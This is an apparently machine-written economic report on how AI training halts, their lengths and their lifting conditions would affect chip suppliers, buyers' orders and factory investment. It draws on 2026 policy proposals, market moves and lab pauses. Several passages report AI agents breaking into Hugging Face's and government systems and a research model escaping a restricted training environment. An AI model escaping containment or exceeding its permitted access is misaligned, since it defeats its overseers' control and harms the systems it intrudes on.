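# How the length and lifting conditions of an AI training halt would shape chip suppliers' losses

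## Three kinds of AI halt and the chip suppliers exposed to them

An AI training halt is a ban on the largest training runs, called frontier runs, which produce the most capable AI models. In a frontier run, a developer feeds an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People who want a halt doubt that developers can control what the next runs will produce. Chip makers would bear part of the cost of a halt, because a lab that may not train has less reason to buy chips.

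No global halt has taken place, but proposals have multiplied since 2023, and they differ in how training would resume. A fixed-term halt bans frontier training until a date announced in advance. An open-ended conditional halt lasts until a stated condition holds. Run-by-run approval requires a permit, which the regulator may grant, delay or refuse, for each large training run. The lifting condition is what somebody must show, and to whom, before training may resume.

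Chip suppliers are the firms that design, make or package AI chips or supply the memory for them. They have to decide now what they will have to sell in six months and which factories they will own in four years. Their losses from a halt therefore depend on how long it lasts, how long they expect it to last, and how far they can trust that expectation.

### Terms with a minimum and no maximum

The best-known proposal to specify a length dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause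 quickly. The labs went on training, and the letter is now mainly of historical interest, although its text still appears in legislative papers such as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of a bill against building new AI data centres.

Even this letter did not strictly propose a fixed-term halt, because "at least" six months sets only a minimum. A supplier in March 2023 could have concluded that training would not resume before the autumn, but not whether it would resume then. The same wording recurs in 2026 in company announcements and draft law. Serious proposals rarely set a true fixed term, with a date on which the ban lapses whatever has happened in the meantime, probably because advocates want the time for a purpose and do not want the ban to end before they have achieved it.

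### Halts with a condition instead of a date

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories named no body to certify that either condition had been met. A supplier could follow opinion polls and surveys of researchers, but could not use them to determine when the ban would end.

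The scope of that ban is also uncertain. It covers superintelligence, so if regulators set the threshold high, labs could keep training large models and buying chips for them. The Business and Human Rights Centre, in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, reported a broader appeal against frontier AI as a whole. The word "moratorium" does not by itself specify a length or a test for ending the halt.

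Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that includes a conditional halt. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on a wider class of "advanced" systems. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train, start at once, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Outside estimates put GPT-4, a 2023 model, above that threshold, so the pause would apply well beyond today's few largest training runs. The threshold could also change, because the department's secretary would have full authority to define "advanced", as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

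A supplier can track this lifting condition far more easily than scientific consensus. Analysts can count appointments and read draft rules, and they know that federal rule-making often takes more than a year. They would still have to guess at politics, since a president could hurry the staffing to end the pause or leave posts empty to prolong it. The bill's prospects are poor, though perhaps better than they were at first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections returned a Democratic majority, Wilkins described it as gaining support, with the party's moderates uncommitted.

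*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also lists export controls among the means of preventing superintelligence abroad. A supplier could therefore lose American training orders to the pause and foreign orders to the controls, and nothing in the summary links the end of the pause to the end of the controls.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. If the talks succeeded, restrictions would stay until developers knew with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely,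 and Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. Under this plan, a chip supplier could face either a fairly early restart or a very long wait, so averaging the two would give a poor estimate of the halt's length.

### Permits, vetoes and licences

Policy papers propose requiring permission for each training run more often than bills do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes "pre-approvals" among the next steps for national rules that apply above a given amount of computing power. It also proposes an international agency to certify such rules, and would bar states without certified rules from importing advanced chips. A chip exporter's sales would then depend on both the customer's permit and the certification of the customer's country. Under the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a network of national safety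 institutes would instead audit developers above a computing threshold, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Either system would need a way to check what happens inside a data centre. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on frontier development can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

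Among current American bills, the one from Sanders and Casar comes closest to a permit system. Once the pause ended, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Wilkins calls this, in effect, a permitting process. But the charter would apply to the company rather than to individual training runs, and final approval would come after training. Whether officials could delay a single run at the planning stage would depend on rules the department has not yet written.

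Three other bills stop further short of it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would let the Commerce Department block a release. It would also let the department's AI centre hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development.

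All three would give the government power to block dangerous models, and none, on this account, requires a developer to ask permission before each run. The SAFE draft's clause on inputs may matter more to chip suppliers than any licence for releases, because computing power is the obvious input to limit. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, giving suppliers long notice of the routine rules, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, with hardly any notice to suppliers.

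The United States already has a licensing system of sorts for model releases. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, traces it to June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of one class of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. As of October, the government had not published the framework behind such decisions, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Delaying a release postpones demand for the chips that would have served the new model to customers, but training can continue during the delay.

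If the law requires a permit, no training run can begin until an official approves it, so slow approvals alone could delay chip purchases. Under a veto system, buyers can plan on going ahead because runs begin unless an official blocks them.

Approving training runs one at a time also spreads a supplier's risk, which a general ban does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers plan ten equal runs in a year and each has a 60 per cent chance of approval. The supplier can expect orders for six runs on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from that average, is √(10 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 1.5 runs. If a single decision settles all ten, the average is still six, but the standard deviation rises to about 4.9 because the supplier gets either every order or none. Actual decisions would fall between these two cases, because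 one agency would make them under one policy and an accident at one lab could stop approvals for all.

### Amodei's pacing proposals and the White House accord

Two 2026 essays by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, stop short of calling for a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, asked the industry to slow the rate at which models gain capability, but said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, but he thought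 an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first, the benefits of AI, and a belief that developers can build it safely. He also outlined a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. During that period, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. The rule would restrict how a lab uses a finished model but would still allow it to train.

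Another part of Amodei's position is closer to run-by-run control. In the passage that Lifland quotes, he would let the government block releases, as well as internal training and deployment, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. He therefore rejects a general halt but accepts that officials might halt a particular run. Suppliers would be exposed to vetoes of individual runs rather than to a permit system.

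Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days, as an experiment, before using that model in research on more capable ones. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by "at least six weeks, from November to January", according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company would postpone further if necessary. A separate restriction has an explicit lifting condition. Anthropic is holding back general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect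 misuse, improve, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

None of this would necessarily reduce chip orders by much. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues. That figure comes from a forecasting model and concerns capabilities, not hardware, but the continuing research also uses chips. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would spend the time and computing power on post-training, the later stages that refine a model. That was only a guess, but a lab that did this could delay a run for six weeks without leaving chips idle.

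The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is even further from a halt. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to voluntary standards, under which they would work with independent auditors and try to keep their tools from breaking into other systems. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, attended the meeting, and President Trump repeated his support there for building data centres quickly. The day therefore encouraged chip suppliers more than it threatened them. Hashim and colleagues report that the government has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

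### The supply chain and its lead times

Several companies are involved in making an AI chip. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD design and sell the processor but have no factories to make it. A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and packagers, including TSMC, join the two into one unit. The main customers are cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which use the chips themselves or rent them to AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also designs its own chips. Because so much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan and South Korea, a fall in American training would reduce their exports.

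A halt would cause different losses for each kind of firm in the chain. A chip designer has few factory costs, but it has ordered from the foundry in advance and may hold chips that only data centres want. Foundries and memory makers own expensive plants and must keep paying for them when orders stop. A memory maker can switch some of its capacity to ordinary memory for servers and phones, which reduces its losses if those markets can absorb the extra supply.

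The expected end date of a halt matters because of lead time, the time between deciding to produce or expand and having chips to sell. An advanced processor takes roughly three months or more to manufacture, and packaging, testing and assembly into servers add to that. A new factory commonly takes two to four years. Suppliers therefore have to commit to production before they know what demand will be when the chips are ready.

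If a halt lasts 12 months and a chip has a lead time of six months (both figures are invented), a supplier that knows the end date can restart production in month 6 and have chips ready when training resumes. A supplier that learns of the end only when it comes, and waits until then to restart production, has its first new chips in month 18. It therefore has no new chips to sell to training customers for the first six months after the halt. It could avoid this gap by building stock early, but the stock could lose value if the halt continued. A minimum notice period before lifting would shorten the gap.

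Suppliers face the same difficulty with factories, over a longer period. Suppose a plant takes three years to build. If a fixed 12-month halt began when construction did, it would end two years before the plant opened, and a company that expected demand to return could reasonably keep building. Under a ban that lasts until scientists agree, the plant might open during the halt, and the supplier could not tell from its orders whether it would.

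### Demand that would survive the halt

A training halt would leave existing models running. Every chatbot answer and every step an AI agent takes requires computing, which engineers call inference, and much of the hardware for it is also used for training. A ban on frontier runs would therefore remove only part of chip demand. The data centre moratorium mentioned earlier would affect both uses, because without new buildings customers would soon run short of places to put chips.

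Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how large the training share of chip use is. Labs and cloud companies do not regularly publish how they divide their chips, and they can move the same chip from one job to another within a day. It is also unclear what counts as training. Small experiments, post-training and synthetic data production all use chips for research, and a law against large runs might leave all of them legal. There is no good current estimate of the training share, so loss calculations have to treat it as an unknown.

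Even an accurate share would not be enough to calculate the fall in orders, because a halt also frees chips that customers already own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers own 100 chips and use 40 of them for frontier training. They had planned to buy 50 more this year, 20 for training and 30 to meet growth in inference. If the 40 chips freed by a halt can all do inference, they cover this year's growth with ten to spare, and customers buy nothing. Orders fall by 100 per cent, although training accounted for only 40 per cent of planned purchases. The next year, with the same growth, customers would use the ten spare chips and buy 20 more. In practice the drop would be smaller, because some chips would be in the wrong place or poorly suited to inference, and cheaper computing would attract new uses. Even so, suppliers could lose more sales per month in a short halt than in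 a long one, because the freed chips replace new purchases mainly at the start.

### The claim about not knowing the end date

Not knowing when a halt will end may cost chip suppliers more than the length of the halt does. To make this claim testable, let μ be the average length that a supplier expects from an uncertain halt, and let D be the length of a fixed-term halt that would cost the same supplier just as much. If D is larger than μ, the uncertainty adds to the supplier's losses, and D − μ expresses the added loss in months. If losses rise in proportion to length, uncertainty costs more than length only when D exceeds twice μ.

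Comparing actual proposals will not settle this, because they differ in three respects at once. One is the average expected length. A ban that waits for scientific consensus would probably outlast a six-month pause, and if suppliers lost more under the ban, the extra months might fully explain the difference. Another is the spread around the average. A halt certain to last 12 months and a halt equally likely to last 3 or 21 months have the same average length, but only the second leaves suppliers uncertain about when it will end.

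Two bans with the same average length and the same spread of possible lengths can still differ in how much warning suppliers get, depending on the rule that ends them. If a ban ends when a department has staff and rules, suppliers can watch the posts fill and the drafts appear, and can restart production before the formal announcement. They get no such warning if it ends with an unannounced political decision. The rule also determines whether the ban can return, and whether a lab can end it sooner by doing better safety work.

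A wide spread of possible halt lengths does not always increase a supplier's expected loss. A supplier that closes idle lines after a few months loses less in each later month than it did at the start. An even chance of a 3-month or 21-month halt may therefore cost it less on average than a certain 12-month halt, because the nine months avoided in the short halt would cost more than the nine months added in the long one.

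## How chip buyers would change their orders

When a halt begins, a lab or cloud company with chips on order can take delivery and either store them or use them to run existing models, or it can postpone or cancel the order. The choice depends largely on how long the buyer expects to wait, and it determines whether the supplier loses the sale or only gets the money later.

### What to do with an order

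Storing chips makes sense only if the wait is short. Designers release a better generation roughly every year, so a chip stored for 12 months is a generation behind when it is first used, and the buyer earns nothing from it in the meantime. A buyer might still store chips for a few months to keep its place in a supplier's queue.

Running existing models is a better use of the chips if customers want the extra computing and the buyer has the buildings and power for it. The supplier keeps this sale but may lose a later one because the buyer will need fewer new chips.

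The expected end date matters most when a buyer is choosing between postponing and cancelling an order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that postponing costs the buyer 3 units a month in fees and idle deposits, while cancelling costs 18 units once, in charges and the trouble of rejoining the queue later. A buyer that knows the halt's length will postpone if the halt will last less than six months and cancel if it will last longer.

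Now suppose the halt will last either two months or ten, with even odds, so that the average is six. Cancelling at once costs 18, and postponing until the halt ends also costs 18 on average. The buyer does better to postpone for two months and cancel only if the halt continues. That costs 6 in the short halt and 24 in the long one, or 15 on average. During those two months, the supplier still has the order on its books but has an even chance of losing it.

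In an open-ended halt, the expected wait can also change over time. If the chance of the halt lifting is one in four every month, the expected remaining wait is always four months, and the buyer in this example keeps postponing its order. But if months pass without progress towards the lifting condition, the buyer will probably expect a longer wait and cancel. Many buyers could cancel at about the same time, since they follow the same news.

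Labs that rent chips from cloud companies usually sign long contracts. *AI 减速倡议没能砸垮芯片股* (TMTPost, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's computing agreements from the previous 11 months could cost up to $517 billion, and that the company can end some of them early. If a lab ended such a contract, the cloud company would still own the chips and would look for another customer. It would cut its chip orders only if it doubted it could find one, so cloud companies would bear part of the loss from a short halt.

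### Deferred and lost sales

Some sales missed during a halt are deferred until it ends, while others never take place or go to a rival. As an invented example, if a supplier normally sells 10 units a month for training and sells none during a 12-month halt, it misses 120 sales. If buyers come back for 70 per cent of those units, the supplier recovers 84 and loses 36. If they come back for only 40 per cent, it loses 72, twice as many for a halt of the same length.

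Buyers would probably order less from their existing suppliers after an open-ended halt than after a fixed-term halt of the same length. A cloud company that expects training to resume in 12 months has little reason to redesign its systems around another supplier's chips. One that expects to wait for years has time to do that, or to develop its own chips as Google has done. It may also commit its chip budget to something else. Even if the halt ended after 12 months, the supplier would already have lost some of its customers.

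Labs would not make up all the training they had missed. A lab that had planned to train two models during the halt would probably skip them and train the next one on the newest chips on sale. The chip designer might then recover much of its lost revenue, while the older chips already made for the original orders stayed unsold.

Some deferred sales depend on whether the buyer can still pay. Sharecast News (2026) reported that US chip shares fell on 28 April 2026 after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues that the company might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. A long halt would leave labs without new models to sell, which could raise the same doubt about orders that suppliers had counted as only delayed.

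### Order patterns under the three regimes

A fixed-term halt would produce a gap in orders, then a rush that starts well before the halt ends. With the 12-month halt and six-month lead time used earlier, a buyer that wants to train on the first permitted day has to order by month 6. Buyers that expect a queue would order even earlier, and some would order more than they need, intending to cancel the surplus. This kind of exaggerated demand grows as orders pass from customer to supplier, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect.

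Factory capacity limits how quickly suppliers can fill such a rush of orders. In the example above, buyers want 84 deferred units on top of the usual 10 a month. If the supplier can make 12 a month and has built no stock, only 2 a month can go toward the backlog, which then takes 42 months to clear. At 15 a month, it takes about 17 months. Few buyers would wait three and a half years for a chip, so even a halt with a known end would turn some deferred sales into lost ones.

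Under an open-ended conditional halt, suppliers would go a long time with few or no orders, though buyers might briefly resume ordering before the halt ended. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law, for example, buyers might start ordering again on news that the new department had filled most of its posts, then stop if a confirmation vote failed. Once the halt ended, buyers would all order at about the same time.

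If regulators approved training runs one at a time, chip orders would come in irregular bursts. A permit for one large run could release an order for a whole cluster of chips, and the supplier might then receive no more orders until the next permit. If a decision takes two months and chip delivery takes six, a lab that waits for its permit before ordering can begin training eight months after it applies. A lab that orders when it applies can begin after six months, but it may end up with chips for a run that the regulator refuses. Labs would therefore press suppliers for orders they could cancel cheaply.

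A supplier loses little when a buyer refuses chips during a shortage, because the next customer in the queue takes them. It loses much more once supply has caught up with demand.

### How far approvals average out

When runs are approved or refused separately, the decisions partly balance out, as the earlier example of ten runs showed. Insurers rely on the same principle, called pooling, when they cover thousands of houses that are unlikely to burn down together. For chips, the effect of pooling depends on the number of runs and how correlated the decisions are.

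Take n runs of equal size, each with probability p of approval. Let ρ be the correlation between any two decisions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The standard deviation of the approved share is then

√[p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n].

If ten training runs each have a 70% chance of getting a permit and the decisions are independent, the share approved has a standard deviation of about 0.145, or about 1.5 runs around the expected seven. If the decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 0.34, or 3.4 runs. These inputs are invented because no regulator has yet issued such permits.

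A correlation of 0.5 implies large changes in policy. It arises, for example, if the regulator approves each run with probability 0.91 in seven years out of ten and with probability 0.21 in the other three. The supplier would typically see nine approvals in a lenient year and two in a strict one. It would see between six and eight, the range around the average, in only about 15 per cent of years, compared with about 70 per cent if decisions were independent.

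Increasing the number of runs from ten to 100 lowers the standard deviation from 0.145 to 0.046 if decisions are independent, but only from 0.34 to 0.33 if their correlation is 0.5. A supplier cannot spread the risk of a policy change by finding more customers in the same country. It could spread some of that risk by selling in countries with separate regulators, if export rules allowed.

Runs also differ in size. If one run uses half of the chips and nine smaller ones share the rest equally, the standard deviation is about 0.24 even when decisions are independent. A handful of labs do most frontier training, so suppliers should expect large swings under this regime even if the regulator judges each case on its merits.

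### The market reaction of 14 September 2026

Share prices give some idea of who investors think would lose if buyers ordered less. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing. On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, chipmakers' shares fell around the world, and shares in three of their largest customers rose.

Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reported that Nvidia closed 3.4 per cent lower and weighed on the market more than any other company. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported that AMD was down 4 per cent. Fan (2026), in *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元*, cited a preliminary estimate that chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $500 billion in value worldwide. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade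 is here*, gave morning prices for the cloud companies, so the last four rows of the table do not show closing moves.

| Company | Business | Change on 14 September | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Processor designs | −9.7% | TMTPost |
| SK Hynix | Memory | −6.3% | TMTPost |
| ASML | Chip-making machines | −6% | Fan |
| Intel | Processors | −5.6% | TMTPost |
| Micron | Memory | −5.3% | TMTPost |
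| Broadcom | Custom and networking chips | −4.8% | TMTPost |
| Samsung | Memory and other electronics | −4.0% | TMTPost |
| AMD | AI chips and processors | −4% | The News International |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% | Choe |
| Alphabet | Cloud, AI models | almost +2% (morning) | Roytburg |
| Microsoft | Cloud | +1.6% (morning) | Roytburg |
| Meta | Social media, AI models | about +1.4% (morning) | Roytburg |
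| Amazon | Cloud, retail | about −1.6% (morning) | Roytburg |

Alphabet and Meta probably kept their morning gains. Their stock-market sector, communication services, ended the day up 2.79 per cent, while technology fell 1.67 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI keeps improving fast, Microsoft, Amazon and Google must keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and "digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their capital spending fell, leaving them with more cash. Luria compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it had. On this argument, chip suppliers would lose the spending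 that their customers saved.

The technology analyst Dan Ives did not expect spending to fall. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Ives wrote, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up, and Chinese labs were not slowing. Billy Leung, a strategist at Global X in Sydney, also thought spending on chips, power and infrastructure would not change. In Cailian Press (2026), *“AI领头羊”放慢节奏影响几何？*, Leung argued that slower research would shift money towards earning a return on existing models.

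Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo in Singapore, took a position between the two. Chanana told Cailian Press that technology valuations assumed continued rapid progress in models and might come under more scrutiny, but that the gloom could be temporary. Chanana expected that projects already under way would protect suppliers of memory, networking, cooling and power equipment, and that attention to safety would increase spending on security and monitoring. Fan also quotes Chanana's warning that the industry could have too much memory if new factories opened faster than demand grew.

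These forecasts differ partly because they concern different slowdowns. Ives described two labs slowing down while others raced to catch up, but a global halt would forbid that race. Leung described slower research with growing commercial use. Luria's argument fits a halt that binds everyone, but Luria doubted one was coming because no lab had announced a moratorium on training.

Cloud companies' decisions would also depend on how long they expected the halt to last. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so a company would gain little by stopping construction for a six-month halt with a known end. In an open-ended halt, it could stop with less fear of lacking capacity when training resumed, which makes Luria's prediction more plausible. Growing use of existing models would limit the cutbacks in both cases.

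Brent crude also climbed above $108 a barrel on the morning of 14 September before settling at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 per cent that day for the first time in nearly three years, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88 per cent. Altman had also said OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to list its shares, which would delay a large source of cash for a major chip user. American chip shares were already 14 per cent below their June peak, according to Cailian Press.

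Oil and bond yields do not easily explain why chipmakers fell while Alphabet and Microsoft rose, so talk of a slowdown probably caused much of the gap. But the gap does not show how much investors thought chipmakers would lose if a slowdown happened. Nvidia's 3.4 per cent fall could reflect a new 10 per cent chance of the company losing 34 per cent of its value, or a 34 per cent chance of it losing 10 per cent.

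The losses did not last long. The Dow Jones index fell another 328 points on 15 September as oil prices and bond yields kept rising (Dittman, 2026, *Dow Loses 328 Points While Waiting for the Fed*), and shares dropped again on 16 September when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. On 17 September the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a common measure of chip shares, rose 3.14 per cent. TMTPost found that by that evening Intel was above its pre-sell-off level, Nvidia and Arm were roughly back to theirs, and TSMC's US-listed shares were 0.7 per cent below theirs.

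Bond yields and oil prices had eased by then. Jensen Huang had also predicted that Nvidia's chip sales would double over the next year, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had said that demand for processors far exceeded supply. Both men have an interest in saying so, but SK Hynix had already sold its entire 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. As of 18 September, no company had announced a cut in spending or orders because of the call to slow down.

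### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The 14 September reaction was a response to talk of a slowdown. OpenAI actually paused some of its training twice in 2026, which provides a more direct test, though a small one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, with no end date, until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked and that its models behaved as intended.

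Much of OpenAI's computing continued during its training pause, including smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new safeguards also need chips, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's newsletter *Pacing our model development* still presented greater investment in computing as part of the company's plan for growth.

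The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted a chatbot outside it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It planned to resume after checking its fixes and running more tests in which it tried to defeat its own defences. It would start a fresh run instead of continuing to train the affected model. Restarting a run repeats some of the computation, so a pause can add to the chip time a lab needs.

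OpenAI announced this pause on Friday 25 September without an end date. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), but it gave outsiders no way to track that confidence.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the halt lasted 11 days, which puts its start on 20 September, the day of the escape. A supplier that relied on public announcements would have counted a 28-day halt, from 25 September to 23 October, even though OpenAI was training again for the last 22 of those days.

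Anthropic gave outsiders even less information. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks and had disclosed it only that week. Suppliers may have had better information privately, through the cloud companies that host the labs, but public notices of voluntary pauses came too late to guide production. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. He wanted this for safety, but it would also help chip suppliers plan production.

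Neither OpenAI pause is known to have affected chip orders. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), on the August pause, and Reuters' report on the October restart mention no change in orders or in chip share prices. Shares fell on Monday 28 September, the first trading day after the September announcement. But *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) links the fall to the war between the United States and Iran as well as to fear of AI after an OpenAI model attacked the United Nations, so the effect of the pause can't be cleanly isolated.

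Spending plans did not shrink afterwards either. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) put projected investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Technology shares fell in late October because investors were worried about earnings and cash flow. Alphabet's shares lost about 12 per cent in one day after it reported weaker cash flow and continued heavy spending. That fits Luria's view that investors would welcome lower spending by the cloud companies, although it isn't evidence of how they would react to a halt.

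The swings in November had other causes and are not evidence about a training halt. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the Philadelphia index rose 14 per cent on 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive, and fell almost 8 per cent the next day.

Pauses this short were unlikely to change chip orders. An 11-day pause at one lab ended before a buyer could usefully alter a delivery, and other customers wanted the chips anyway. Repeated pauses could matter more. OpenAI expects to stop training again as new problems emerge, and a buyer that plans for frequent interruptions has a reason to choose chips that can switch easily between training and running models, even if it orders the same number.

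## Capacity investment: when suppliers would build, wait or cancel

None of the company pauses of 2026 lasted long enough to change a factory plan. A halt of a year or more could, because foundries and memory makers are now deciding on plants that will open in 2029 or 2030. An advanced chip plant has little use beyond making chips, so a supplier that builds one and then finds too few buyers cannot recover most of what it spent. When a halt begins, the supplier can keep building, cancel the project, or wait until it knows more about when training will resume.

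### The option to wait

A company that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option. It has the right to build, but once it builds, it loses the freedom to choose. Economists call the value of that freedom the option to wait.

Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used the idea to explain why business investment swings so much over the economic cycle. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that, with plausible inputs, a project should be worth about twice its cost before a company commits. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) drew this research together in their book *Investment under Uncertainty*. The theory applies widely because most investment spending is largely irreversible and companies can delay it, as Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out.

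Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory costs 100. It will be worth 150 if the halt lifts within a year (probability 0.6) and 30 if it does not. A supplier that builds now gets a factory worth 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 30 = 102 on average, so its expected gain is 2. If it waits a year and builds only if the halt has lifted, it gains 50 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses nothing. Discounted at 10 per cent for the year's delay, that expected gain is worth 0.6 × 50 / 1.1 = 27.3 today. The supplier should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

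If the supplier were certain that the halt would lift within the year, building now would gain 50 and waiting would gain 45.5. With these payoffs, building now breaks even when the chance of lifting is 58 per cent but beats waiting only above 94 per cent. Between those two figures, the supplier would delay a plant that it expected to be profitable. An investor could easily mistake the delay for a loss of faith in AI demand.

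### Why the bad outcomes count most

In the working-paper version of the same article, Bernanke (1980) argues that a company should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected regret. Expected regret is the chance that later news will show the investment was a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the factory example, the cost of delay is a year's interest on the possible gain, or about 2.7 on average. The expected regret is 0.4 × 70 = 28, since the supplier has a 40 per cent chance of owning a factory worth 70 less than it cost.

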